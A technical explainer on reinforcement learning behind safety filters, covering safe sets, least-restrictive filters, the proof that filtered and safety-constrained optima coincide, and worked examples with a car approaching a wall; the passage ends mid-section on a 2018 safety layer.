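# Does reinforcement learning behind a safety filter find the best safe policy?

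## What a safety filter does to the problem a learner solves

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a program, called the agent, learns to act through trial and error. The agent observes the state of a system, picks an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. When the agent controls a car, a drone or a factory robot, some of its errors break things, so engineers often place a safety filter between the agent and the machine. The filter is a rule that takes the current state and the agent's proposed action and returns the action the machine will execute. It leaves harmless actions unchanged and replaces dangerous ones with safer ones.

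In work on finite models, the filter is usually called a shield. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues computed the shield before learning began, from a formal safety requirement and a coarse model of the environment, and did not change the learning algorithm. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) divides a filter into a monitor, which evaluates each proposed command, and an intervention, which replaces the unsafe ones.

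A filter of this kind also changes the system the agent learns about. If the agent proposes full throttle and the filter brakes instead, the agent observes the consequences of braking and attributes them to full throttle. The behaviour that earns the most reward in this altered system may or may not be the best safe behaviour in the original one.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent usually knows neither $P$ nor $r$ and has to learn from what it observes.

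A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for acting: for each state it gives a probability distribution over actions or, in the deterministic case, a single action. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along a run,

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much distant rewards count. A reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

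The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. For the best policy these become $V^*$ and $Q^*$, which satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a} Q^*(s,a), \qquad Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^*(s').$$

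In words, the highest expected return from a state is the maximum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. When rewards are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, the equation has exactly one bounded solution. If two bounded value functions differ by at most $D$ in any state, putting each into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most $\gamma D$. A solution is unchanged by this step, so two solutions must be equal.

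Q-learning estimates $Q^*$ from observed transitions. It moves the estimate for $(s,a)$ towards the observed reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, and then acts by choosing the action with the highest estimate. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected return. Many are actor-critic methods, in which a learned value function (the critic) helps estimate that direction for the policy (the actor).

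### A car approaching a wall

A small example makes the definitions concrete. A car drives straight at a wall. Its state is the pair $(d, v)$, with $d$ the distance to the wall in metres and $v$ the speed in metres per second. Once a second the agent chooses an acceleration $a$ between $-2$ and $2$. The speed and distance then become

$$v' = \max(0,\, v + a), \qquad d' = d - v'.$$

The car cannot reverse. It fails when $d < 0$, so standing with its bumper against the wall, at $d = 0$ and $v = 0$, is not a failure. An acceleration of 1 takes it from $(10, 3)$ to $(6, 4)$.

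The dynamics are deterministic, so $P$ assigns probability 1 to a single next state. They also understate braking distance, because the car moves for the whole second at its new speed. Braking from 4 to 2 metres per second therefore takes 2 metres, whereas a real car braking evenly would cover 3.

The set-up does not specify a reward. Which states are dangerous depends only on the dynamics and on what counts as failure, so the same states are dangerous whether the car is rewarded for reaching the wall quickly, smoothly, or on little fuel.

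### States that have not failed yet, and states that are safe

The failure set $F$ contains the states that must never occur; for the car, these are all states with $d < 0$. Being outside $F$ now does not guarantee being able to stay outside it. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the basic difficulty of safety-critical control is that actions that break no constraint now can lead to states from which failure is unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge. The car approaching the wall has not hit it at $(1, 5)$, but even full braking takes it to $(-2, 3)$, which is in $F$.

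The safe set, written $\Omega^*$, excludes such doomed states and contains every state from which the agent can avoid failure forever. It is also called the maximal controlled-invariant set. "Controlled-invariant" means that some policy can keep the system inside the set forever, and "maximal" means that no larger set outside $F$ has this property.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that no policy can keep the system safe with certainty from a state outside $\Omega^*$. Suppose some fixed policy never fails from a state $s$ outside $\Omega^*$. Let $C$ be the set of all states from which that policy never fails. From any state in $C$, the policy can reach only states in $C$, since otherwise it would sometimes fail. $C$ is therefore controlled-invariant, and adding it to $\Omega^*$ gives a larger controlled-invariant set,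 which contradicts the maximality of $\Omega^*$.

Failure from a state outside $\Omega^*$ may still be unlikely, because a single very bad outcome with probability one in a million is enough to exclude the state. The definition therefore fits systems whose disturbances have a known bound better than systems in which any disturbance is possible, however unlikely.

Inside the safe set, the safe action set holds all actions after which the system is certain to remain in it:

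$$A_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{a : \text{every } s' \text{ with } P(s'|s,a) > 0 \text{ lies in } \Omega^*\}.$$

Oh and colleagues also show that the policies which never fail from any starting point in $\Omega^*$ are exactly those that choose only actions in $A_{\text{safe}}$. A policy that does this stays in $\Omega^*$ at every step and so never fails. If a policy can choose an action outside $A_{\text{safe}}$, it has some chance of leaving $\Omega^*$, and once outside, some chance of failing.

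*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) makes the same distinction in control engineering notation. It defines one constraint for the present moment and a separate set of inputs that guarantee the constraint holds at all later times. A filter that checks only the present constraint would let the car drive to $(1, 5)$.

### The filtered process

A safety filter is a function $\phi$ that takes a state $s$ and a proposed action $a$ and returns the executed action $\phi(s,a)$. The permitted action set in a state is the set of actions the filter can return there. This set may leave out safe actions if the filter is too restrictive, or include unsafe ones if the filter has errors.

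A least-restrictive filter, or perfect filter, meets two conditions in every state of $\Omega^*$: it always returns an action from $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$, and it returns the proposal itself whenever the proposal already lies in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$. Its permitted action set and the safe action set are then the same. The definition does not settle which safe action should replace an unsafe one. A common choice is projection, which takes the nearest permitted action:

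$$\phi(s,a) = \arg\min_{u \text{ permitted in } s} \|u - a\|^2.$$

A filter can also replace an unsafe action by handing control to a fixed fallback such as an emergency brake. At $(4, 3)$ the safe accelerations are those from $-2$ to $0$, so projection changes a proposal of $+2$ to $0$, while the emergency brake changes it to $-2$. Both filters are least-restrictive, but projection takes the car to $(1, 3)$ and the emergency brake takes it to $(3, 1)$.

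The agent does not see any of this substitution. From its side of the filter, it proposed $+2$ at $(4, 3)$ and the car moved to $(1, 3)$. It learns in a different decision process, the filtered MDP, which has the same actions and discount factor but its own transitions and rewards:

$$P_\phi(s'|s,a) = P(s'|s,\phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s,\phi(s,a)).$$

Its states are those in $\Omega^*$, since an agent that starts there behind a least-restrictive filter never leaves. As long as the filter's output depends only on the current state and proposal, the filtered process is an ordinary MDP with its own Bellman equation:

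$$V^*_\phi(s) = \max_{a \in A} \Big[ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,\phi(s,a))\, V^*_\phi(s') \Big].$$

The maximum is taken over all proposals, including unsafe ones. For a filter with memory, such as one that keeps braking for three seconds after it intervenes, this form holds only if the state also records the remaining braking time.

Under projection at $(4, 3)$, proposals of $0.5$, $1$ and $2$ all become $0$ and lead to the same reward and next state, so the agent cannot distinguish them by their results. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this mapping of several proposals to one executed action "action aliasing". Aliasing can hamper a learning algorithm even where the filter does not lower the best attainable return.

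The filter can be treated as part of the environment or as the last stage of the policy, and Markgraf and colleagues compare the two. The car moves identically under both descriptions, but the critic trains on different data and gradients reach the policy by a different path. At $(4, 3)$, for example, the learner records the proposed action $+2$ if the filter is part of the environment, and the executed action $0$ if it is part of the policy.

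A third way of placing the filter avoids replacing the agent's actions. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a shield that gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. The agent picks from the list, so the proposed and executed actions are the same. This is straightforward when there are a handful of actions. With continuous accelerations, the list becomes a region that varies from state to state, and the algorithm has to be able to choose from within it.

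### Never failing, rarely failing, and failing within a budget

Safety filters come from a tradition in which safety means that failure never happens. Much of the literature on safe reinforcement learning uses a weaker definition, and the best safe policy depends on the definition. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) catalogues seven formulations, of which the following three matter most for a filter.

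A never-fail constraint requires that, with probability 1, the state stays outside $F$ at every step:

$$\Pr[s_t \notin F \text{ for all } t] = 1.$$

A limit on the probability of failure allows a small chance $\delta$ of ever entering $F$ within a horizon of $H$ steps:

$$\Pr[s_t \in F \text{ for some } t \le H] \le \delta.$$

A budget on expected cost attaches a cost $c(s,a)$ to undesirable states or actions and caps the expected total at $\xi$, often with a discount factor $\gamma_c$ of its own:

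$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma_c^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \xi.$$

The cost budget is the most popular of these, largely because the cost has the same mathematical form as the return. An algorithm can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and otherwise work much as before.

Cost budgets and probability limits are easy to confuse when the cost is 1 for each step in a failure state and 0 otherwise. Suppose one policy fails in 1% of its episodes and spends 50 steps in the failure set each time, while another fails in half of its episodes for a single step each time. Both have an expected cost of 0.5, but their failure probabilities differ by a factor of fifty. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the failure probabilities over all steps, which equals the expected number of steps in failure. Capping that expected number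 at 0.01 therefore guarantees a failure probability of at most 1%, and the actual probability is usually lower.

The guarantee requires undiscounted costs. With $\gamma_c = 0.9$, one visit to the failure set at step 50 adds about 0.005 to the discounted cost, so a policy that always crashes at step 50, ending the episode, would satisfy a budget of 0.01.

A limit on the expected number of failures is equivalent to a limit on the probability of failure when costs are undiscounted and every episode stops at its first failure, because the number of failures can then only be 0 or 1. In general the two constraints differ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) therefore extends a constrained learning method from cost budgets to probability limits, since a robot's specification tends to concern the chance of a collision during an episode.

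The never-fail constraint is the extreme case of both, with $\delta$ or $\xi$ set to zero. Oh and colleagues argue for it where failure is catastrophic, because a budget allows rare disasters on individual runs as long as the average stays low. Wachi and colleagues note that stricter constraints usually lower reward. With $\delta$ at zero, even a remote chance of failure rules out an action. A least-restrictive filter enforces exactly this constraint, so unless otherwise specified, "constrained optimum" means the highest expected return among policies that never fail.

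### Whether the two optima are the same

For each starting state in $\Omega^*$ there are now two numbers to compare. The constrained optimum is the best return, in the original process, among policies that choose only safe actions:

$$V^*_{\text{safe}}(s) = \max_{\pi \text{ safe}} V^\pi(s).$$

The filtered optimum $V^*_\phi(s)$ is the best return from state $s$ that any policy, safe or not, can achieve when every action it proposes passes through the filter. If this equals the best return among safe policies, a standard learning algorithm that solves the filtered MDP also solves the safety-constrained problem, without any knowledge of the constraint.

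A policy developed without regard to its safety filter may fall short of the best safe policy, and training inside the filtered MDP is meant to prevent this. Gros and colleagues point out that projecting a policy does not generally give an optimal result if the learning ignored the projection, since the nearest safe action need not be the best one. Oh and colleagues cite earlier control studies in which a policy unaware of its filter kept proposing unsafe actions and triggering overrides, so the system oscillated at the boundary.

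Mestres and colleagues still write that filters do not directly address optimising a policy under safety constraints. Oh and colleagues prove that the filtered problem and the safety-constrained problem have equal optima when the filter is least-restrictive, but such a filter requires knowing the exact safe set. They say dynamic programming can compute that set only up to about six continuous state dimensions, while the robot car in their experiments produces 40 to 72 sensor readings at each step.

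## Testing whether the filtered optimum is the best safe policy

The filtered optimum equals the constrained optimum only under certain assumptions, most of which an engineer can check before training begins. Oh and colleagues make four:

- The safe set $\Omega^*$ is non-empty and closed (it contains its own boundary), and the transitions, rewards and filter are regular enough for expected returns to exist.
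- Every training episode starts in $\Omega^*$.
- The transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- A least-restrictive filter exists and does not change over time.

From these they derive three conclusions. The system never leaves $\Omega^*$ during training, whatever the learning algorithm proposes. An algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs also converges on the filtered one, provided its usual side conditions hold there. And a policy $\pi$ that is nearly optimal in the filtered MDP is nearly the best safe policy once it runs behind the same filter. If $V^{\pi}_\phi$ denotes its return in the filtered MDP, then

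$$V^{\pi}_\phi(s) \ge V^*_\phi(s) - \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } s \in \Omega^* \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V^{\pi_{\text{exec}}}(s) \ge V^*_{\text{safe}}(s) - \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } s \in \Omega^*.$$

The executed policy $\pi_{\text{exec}}$ draws a proposal from $\pi$, passes it through the filter and applies the result. The small number $\varepsilon > 0$ is needed because, with continuous actions, there may be no best policy. If reward grows with speed, and every speed below 10 is safe but 10 itself is not, then for every safe policy there is a slightly faster safe policy that earns more.

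### Why the two optima coincide

The proof compares two Bellman operators. A Bellman operator takes any bounded guess $V$ at the values of the states and returns a new guess, by looking one step ahead. For an executed action $u$, the one-step look-ahead is

$$G_V(s,u) = r(s,u) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,u)\, V(s').$$

In the filtered MDP the agent picks the best proposal out of all actions. In the safety-constrained problem it picks the best action out of the safe ones. The two operators are therefore

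$$(T_\phi V)(s) = \sup_{a \in A} G_V(s,\phi(s,a)), \qquad (T_{\text{safe}} V)(s) = \sup_{u \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} G_V(s,u),$$

where the supremum, sup, is the least upper bound and equals the maximum whenever some action attains it.

Both operators apply the same function $G_V$, so they can differ only if the filter's outputs differ from the safe actions. Under a least-restrictive filter they do not differ: every output is safe, and every safe action $u$ is an output, because $\phi(s,u) = u$. Hence

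$$\{\phi(s,a) : a \in A\} = A_{\text{safe}}(s),$$

and $T_\phi = T_{\text{safe}}$.

Applying the operator to two bounded guesses reduces the largest difference between them to at most $\gamma$ times its size, which is also why the Bellman equation has only one bounded solution. Such an operator is called a contraction, and it has exactly one bounded fixed point, a function it leaves unchanged. The fixed point of $T_\phi$ is $V^*_\phi$, and that of $T_{\text{safe}}$ is $V^*_{\text{safe}}$. Since the operators are the same,

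$$V^*_\phi(s) = V^*_{\text{safe}}(s) \quad \text{for every } s \in \Omega^*.$$

Running $\pi$ in the filtered MDP and running $\pi_{\text{exec}}$ in the original process give the same distribution over states, executed actions and rewards, so $V^{\pi}_\phi = V^{\pi_{\text{exec}}}$. If the value of $\pi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $V^*_\phi$, then the value of $\pi_{\text{exec}}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $V^*_{\text{safe}}$, and $\pi_{\text{exec}}$ executes only safe actions.

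The argument requires only that the filter can output every safe action and no unsafe ones. It doesn't matter which safe action replaces an unsafe one, so projection and the emergency brake have the same optimum even though they replace the car's unsafe accelerations differently. Random replacement also leaves the optimum unchanged, because the average of $G_V$ over some safe actions cannot exceed its supremum over all of them.

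The action that the filter substitutes for an unsafe proposal affects which proposals are optimal and how easily an algorithm finds them. If the filter never outputs some safe action, the optimum may be lower, and it is lower when every optimal safe policy needs that action.

### An example with one safe state

A simple example is a process with a single safe state, three actions and $\gamma = 0.9$. Actions $a$ and $b$ give rewards of 1 and 2, respectively, and leave the system in the safe state. Action $c$ gives a reward of 5 but always leads to failure, after which there is no more reward.

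The safe action set is $\{a, b\}$. Choosing $b$ forever gives $2/(1-0.9) = 20$, and choosing $a$ forever gives 10, so the constrained optimum is 20. Starting from a guess of 0, the Bellman operator produces 2, then 3.8, then 5.42, and each application closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 20.

Four different filters give these results:

| What the filter does | Actions it can return | Optimal return | Return from proposing $c$ once and acting optimally afterwards |
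|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces $c$ by $a$ | $a$, $b$ | 20 | 19 |
| Replaces $c$ by $b$ | $a$, $b$ | 20 | 20 |
| Replaces $c$ by $a$ or $b$ at random | $a$, $b$ | 20 | 19.5 |
| Replaces both $b$ and $c$ by $a$ | $a$ | 10 | 10 |

The filters in the first three rows are least-restrictive, so the optimum is 20 no matter what replaces $c$. The filter in the last row is just as safe but halves the return, because it blocks a safe action.

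In the second row, proposing $c$ is exactly as good as proposing $b$. A learner may learn either, so an optimal policy of a filtered MDP can propose only unsafe actions.

### Policies that leave the safe set

Equality with $V^*_{\text{safe}}$ is only useful if $V^*_{\text{safe}}$ is the best value among all policies that never fail. A policy that left $\Omega^*$ and still never failed might earn more. Oh and colleagues rule this out for stationary policies, which choose actions from the current state alone, by proving that none is certain to stay safe from outside $\Omega^*$.

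In a finite model, the argument also covers policies with memory. Let $W$ be the set of states from which some policy, with or without memory, never fails. Such a policy must start with an action that leads only to states in $W$, because the rest of the policy never fails from those states. $W$ is therefore controlled-invariant and contains no failure state, so it lies inside $\Omega^*$.

With continuous actions, the definition of a safe policy needs more care. Oh and colleagues require the support of the policy to lie inside the safe action set. The support is the smallest closed set of actions that has probability 1 under the policy. With finitely many actions, it is the set of actions the policy sometimes takes, but with continuous actions it can include actions the policy has no chance of taking.

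Suppose every acceleration from 0 up to but not including 1 is safe, but at exactly 1 a clutch slips and the car crashes. A policy that draws its acceleration uniformly between 0 and 1 has probability zero of drawing exactly 1, so it crashes with probability zero. But its support includes 1, so it doesn't count as safe under the definition, which requires every action in the support to be safe. For the same reason, the executed policy behind a perfect filter could fall outside the class of safe policies.

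*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by requiring the policy to choose a safe action with probability 1, and safe actions to lead into the safe set with probability 1. Three of the four people who published the original theorem also worked on this paper.

The two definitions agree when the safe action set is closed, which holds if $\Omega^*$ is closed and the distribution of the next state varies continuously with the action. The optimum is the same under either definition, because deterministic policies that pick only safe actions satisfy both and come arbitrarily close to the optimum.

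### Conditions to check before relying on the equality

Besides requiring that the filter permit exactly the safe actions, the theorem assumes a particular training set-up. The following questions test for it:

1. Does each recorded reward belong to the executed action?
2. Does the filter's output depend only on the proposal and on the state the agent observes?
3. Does the filter stay the same throughout training?
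4. Does every episode start inside the safe set?
5. Will the same filter run after training?

The learner gets the wrong rewards when the software computes them from the proposed action instead of the executed one. In the one-state example, if the filter replaces $c$ with $a$ but the software still gives the learner the reward of 5 for $c$, the system stays in the safe state and the learner's estimated return for always proposing $c$ rises to $5/(1-0.9) = 50$. The learner then proposes $c$ forever, and its actual return is 10, half of what $b$ would give. Without the filter, it would have learned to prefer $b$ after some failures, because $c$ gives 5 once and then nothing.

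The mistake is easy to make when the reward penalizes effort. Markgraf and colleagues use a pendulum task in which the reward falls with the square of the applied torque, so the code has to compute that penalty from the torque after filtering.

Each transition can be stored with either the action the policy proposed or the action executed after filtering. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a proposition that a critic trained on executed actions estimates the value of the filtered policy, while one trained on proposals generally does not match the transitions. This is true if the critic is meant to describe the original process. But a critic trained on proposals is also consistent if its rewards and next states come from the filtered MDP, because proposals are the actions in that MDP.

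Mixing the two conventions can produce wrong value estimates. Suppose a Q-learning agent stores the executed action but takes its maximum over all three actions. The filter never executes $c$, so the estimate for $c$ never changes. If that estimate starts at 30, the estimate for $b$ settles at $2 + 0.9 \times 30 = 29$ and the agent proposes $c$ forever, as it would with any starting value above 20. Taking the maximum only over actions the filter can return fixes this.

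Many practitioners also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. Under a least-restrictive filter, this does not change the optimal value, provided the penalty is never negative and is zero when the filter does not intervene. The penalty cannot raise any return, and the agent can avoid it by directly proposing the action that the filter would have executed. Markgraf and colleagues write that the penalty changes the optimisation goal, and it does lower the return of every policy that triggers the filter.

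If the filter replaces $c$ by $b$ and each intervention carries a penalty of 0.5, proposing $c$ forever gives 15 and proposing $b$ forever gives 20, so the penalty only breaks the tie between them. This argument assumes that the agent can represent any policy. A Gaussian policy puts some probability on unsafe proposals in every state that has them, so a penalty may push it away from the boundary.

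A filter with memory violates the second condition. Suppose the filter replaces $c$ with $a$ and then executes $a$ for the next two steps, whatever the agent proposes. The agent always observes the same state, but proposing $b$ sometimes yields a reward of 2 and sometimes 1, and the average depends on how often the agent has recently proposed $c$.

Adding the number of remaining forced steps to the state gives an ordinary MDP again. Its values are 20 with no forced steps left, 19 with one and 18.1 with two. The equality fails while forced steps remain, because the filter blocks $b$ in those states and so is not least-restrictive. The equality holds at the start only because the best policy never triggers the forced steps.

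*ProSh* (2025) uses a shield that tracks a risk budget, and its learner works in an enlarged MDP whose state includes that budget. Similarly, when a filter reads a sensor the agent lacks, giving the agent the reading removes the confusion this causes.

Each time the filter changes during training, the learner faces a different MDP. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train the filter alongside the policy and hold it fixed during each policy update. They restate the equality as a lemma for deterministic systems, but say it is not a guarantee for the deployed controller, because their learned filter only approximates a perfect one.

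Their policy learns only from data collected under the current filter. Old data can mislead an algorithm that reuses it after the filter changes. Suppose an early version of the filter replaced both $b$ and $c$ by $a$, and a later one lets $b$ through. Old records in which the agent proposed $b$ show a reward of 1, so a learner relying on them has no reason to prefer $b$ to $a$. Records of the executed action remain correct, because $a$ still gives a reward of 1 under the new filter.

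When an episode starts outside the safe set $\Omega^*$, the filter has no safe action to return. Because $\Omega^*$ is maximal, no action is certain to lead into it from an outside state that has not yet failed, so the safe action set there is empty and projection onto it is undefined.

The car at $(1, 5)$ will hit the wall whatever it does, at 3 metres per second under full braking or 7 under full acceleration. The theorem does not cover the choice between braking and accelerating in this case.

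Zhang and colleagues treat it as a separate problem. Where failure is avoidable, their agent maximises return subject to safety, and elsewhere it minimises the worst harm along the run. Their filter minimises the squared change to the proposal plus a weight $\lambda$ times the predicted harm above a threshold. When no action meets the threshold, the predicted harm of the chosen action exceeds the smallest achievable by at most

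$$\frac{\operatorname{diam}(A)^2}{\lambda},$$

where $\operatorname{diam}(A)$ is the largest distance between two actions. The car's accelerations span 4, so a weight of 1,600 brings the excess down to 0.01. The bound requires the filter to find the exact minimum, which a neural network does only approximately, and it concerns predicted harm, which may differ from the real thing.

In one test, a humanoid robot stayed upright and clear of a person after a light push, but after a strong push it gave up its balance and fell away from the person.

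The theorem concerns the return of the policy and filter together, so a trained policy may no longer be optimal if the filter is changed or removed. An agent trained behind a filter that replaces $c$ with $b$ may learn to propose $c$ forever and earn 20. Without the filter, this policy fails on its first step. Behind a filter that replaces $c$ with $a$, it earns 10, although both filters are least restrictive and have the same optimum.

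Wu and colleagues developed a method for competition between robots and state that it requires the same filter in training and deployment. They count an action as safe only if it keeps the robot in its safe set whatever the opponent does. They prove that if both players use perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game restricted to safe actions. An equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only its own.

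The proof again relies on the filter leaving safe actions unchanged. If a player could gain by switching to another safe policy, it could propose that policy in the filtered game and gain there too. The guarantee doesn't cover an opponent willing to play unsafely.

In simulated contests between four-legged robots, their method had a higher win rate than eight other safe learning methods. Their filter is a learned approximation, so these results show that the approach can work in practice but don't test the theorem itself.

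### Two earlier results and what they compare

Two other groups proved similar results before this theorem. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) trained agents on images. An object detector located the obstacles, and a monitor checked each proposed action. The researchers used a theorem prover to derive the monitor from a model of how the agent and the obstacles move. When the monitor rejected an action, the software replaced it with a randomly chosen approved action and gave the agent the reward for the replacement.

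The optimality proof works with policies instead of Bellman operators. A policy that uses only approved actions has the same transitions and rewards with the monitor as without it. Conversely, every policy behind the monitor is equivalent to a policy in the original environment that uses only approved actions, with the probability of the rejected actions spread evenly over the approved ones. The best return behind the monitor therefore equals the best return among policies that use only approved actions.

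From this, Hunt and colleagues conclude that a learning algorithm that finds the optimal policy in the original environment will find the best safe policy behind the monitor. This step needs a stronger premise than they state. An algorithm can succeed in the original environment and fail in the monitored one, so it has to converge to the optimal policy in every environment in a class that includes both.

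"Safe" in their theorem also means approved by the monitor. They assume that an approved action always leads to a state with at least one approved action, but not that the monitor approves every action that is actually safe.

In one of their examples a point moves towards an obstacle with speed $v$. The monitor approves an acceleration $a$ for a time $T$ only if braking afterwards at rate $B$ would still stop the point short of the obstacle:

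$$2B(x - o - \epsilon) > v^2 + (a+B)(aT^2 + 2Tv).$$

Here $x - o$ is the distance to the obstacle and $\epsilon$ is a margin for errors in the detected position. The margin is sensible when the detector is imprecise, but it also makes the monitor reject some safe actions.

They tested the method on four tasks against the same learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), without the monitor. The table gives medians over at least four runs:

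| Task | Final reward, PPO alone | Final reward with monitor | Unsafe actions, PPO alone | Unsafe actions with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting one kind of object and avoiding another | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Keeping a set distance behind another car | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Reaching a goal past obstacles | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Clearing up messes, where hitting an obstacle creates more | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

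The monitor prevented every unsafe action with little or no loss of reward. But these figures compare the monitored agents with another trained agent, so they cannot show whether the monitored agents reached the constrained optimum. In the car-following task, the unmonitored agent earned little more than half as much reward as the monitored one, so the unmonitored agent was evidently far from the best policy.

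Markgraf and colleagues prove a different equality in their Theorem 1, which compares placing the same projection filter in the environment with placing it in the policy. The system behaves identically in both set-ups, so every policy in one has a counterpart with the same return in the other. The proof requires each permitted action to be the filter's output for at least one proposed action, which holds for projection because it leaves permitted actions unchanged.

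The result is useful to someone deciding how to build the software, since neither design has a higher optimum. But both designs permit the same actions, so the theorem doesn't show whether the filter is too strict. Filters can be strict in this setting. The researchers assume that the permitted actions form a convex set, so that the nearest permitted action is always unique, and they note that engineers often build such sets as inner approximations, which can leave out safe actions.

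Oh and colleagues object that neither earlier work characterises the maximal controlled-invariant set, so neither can establish that the learned policy is the best one for the original safety problem. The objection is fair, although the central step of their proof is close to the earlier proofs. Their main contributions are to compare the learned policy with the best of all policies that never fail, and to give a condition on the filter under which the two perform equally well.

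When the filter replaces both $b$ and $c$ with $a$, the best return among approved policies is 10, while the constrained optimum is 20. The optimality result of Hunt and colleagues applies to this filter, but its optimum is the return of 10. Theorem 1 of Markgraf and colleagues also applies and gives 10 for either way of using the filter. The theorem of Oh and colleagues does not apply, because $b$ is a safe action that the filter never returns.

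## Comparing the actions a filter permits with the actions that are truly safe

A practical filter can differ from a least-restrictive one in two ways. First, it can permit actions that lead out of the safe set, which puts the system at risk. This can also raise the filtered optimum above the constrained optimum, because the learner can collect rewards that no safe policy could reach. Second, the filter can block actions that would have kept the system in the safe set, which is not dangerous but may lower the filtered optimum. We can compute both effects exactly for the car approaching a wall.

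### The car's safe set

Full braking lowers the car's speed by 2 every second until it stops. From speed $v$ the car therefore covers another

$$B(v) = \max(0, v-2) + \max(0, v-4) + \max(0, v-6) + \dots$$

metres. This braking distance is 0 metres from speed 2, 2 metres from speed 4, 6 metres from speed 6 and 20 metres from speed 10. A state is safe exactly when the wall is at least that far away:

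$$\Omega^* = \{(d,v) : d \ge B(v)\}.$$

If $d \ge B(v)$, the car can stop in time by braking fully. Conversely, if $d < B(v)$, every sequence of accelerations makes the car hit the wall, because full braking gives the lowest possible speed after any $k$ seconds and so covers the least ground.

Take the car at $(10, 4)$. An acceleration $a$ between 0 and 2 brings it to distance $6 - a$ and speed $4 + a$. Its braking distance is then $(2 + a) + a = 2 + 2a$, so the new state is safe if

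$$6 - a \ge 2 + 2a, \quad\text{that is,}\quad a \le \tfrac{4}{3}.$$

Negative accelerations leave the car slower and further from the wall, so they are safe as well. At the limit of $4/3$, the car reaches a speed of 5.33 with 4.67 metres left. Under full braking, it travels 3.33 metres, then another 1.33, and stops with its bumper against the wall.

### Filters that check only the next step

Suppose an engineer writes a simpler filter that permits any action after which $d \ge 0$. At $(10, 4)$ every acceleration passes, because even $a = 2$ leaves the car 4 metres from the wall. That action takes the car to $(4, 6)$, where only full braking passes, and full braking takes it to $(0, 4)$. No action passes there, because even full braking brings the car to $d = -2$.

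The engineer has to decide what the filter does in a state like $(0, 4)$. The filter can relax the constraint and return the action that violates it least, but the permitted action set then contains an unsafe action. In this case that action is full braking, which puts the car 2 metres into the wall. Alternatively, the software can end the episode.

Ending the episode does not always teach the learner to avoid such states. Suppose the car earns 1 for each metre it covers, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the episode ends without further reward when no action passes the check. The best safe plan from $(10, 4)$ accelerates by $4/3$ and then brakes fully, which gives

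$$5.33 + 0.9 \times 3.33 + 0.81 \times 1.33 = 9.41.$$

With the next-step filter, the learner can drive 6 metres and then 4, for a return of $6 + 0.9 \times 4 = 9.6$. An algorithm that solves this filtered problem perfectly therefore learns to drive at the wall.

In this example, any penalty above about 0.23 for getting stuck would make the safe plan better, but no single penalty works for every problem. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) train agents in a process where each blocked action ends the episode with a penalty. Their method requires the filter to permit at least one other action in any state where it blocks one. Without this property, they point out, the optimal policy may still run into a blocked action no matter how large the finite penalty is, because rewards collected earlier can outweigh it.

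One experiment by Wagener and colleagues probably shows this effect. A simulated two-legged robot called a half-cheetah earned reward for running fast and had to keep one of its links within a range of heights. One version of the filter predicted the link's height after the proposed action and intervened if that height fell outside a slightly narrower range. This filter prevented every violation in training, but the trained policy was consistently unsafe without it. The researchers think this probably happened because the filter blocked every action in some states. A second version, which planned several steps ahead, produced policies that stayed safe without the filter.

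### The safety layer of 2018

An early next-step filter for neural network policies came from Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*. They call it a safety layer. It handles measurable quantities, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall, that have to stay within a limit. Write $c(s)$ for such a quantity and $C$ for its upper limit. A small neural network $g$ learns how strongly the action affects the quantity over one step:

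$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top a.$$

The safety layer returns the action nearest to the proposal for which the predicted value stays at or below $C$. Because the prediction is linear in the action, this projection has a closed form when at most one limit is active:

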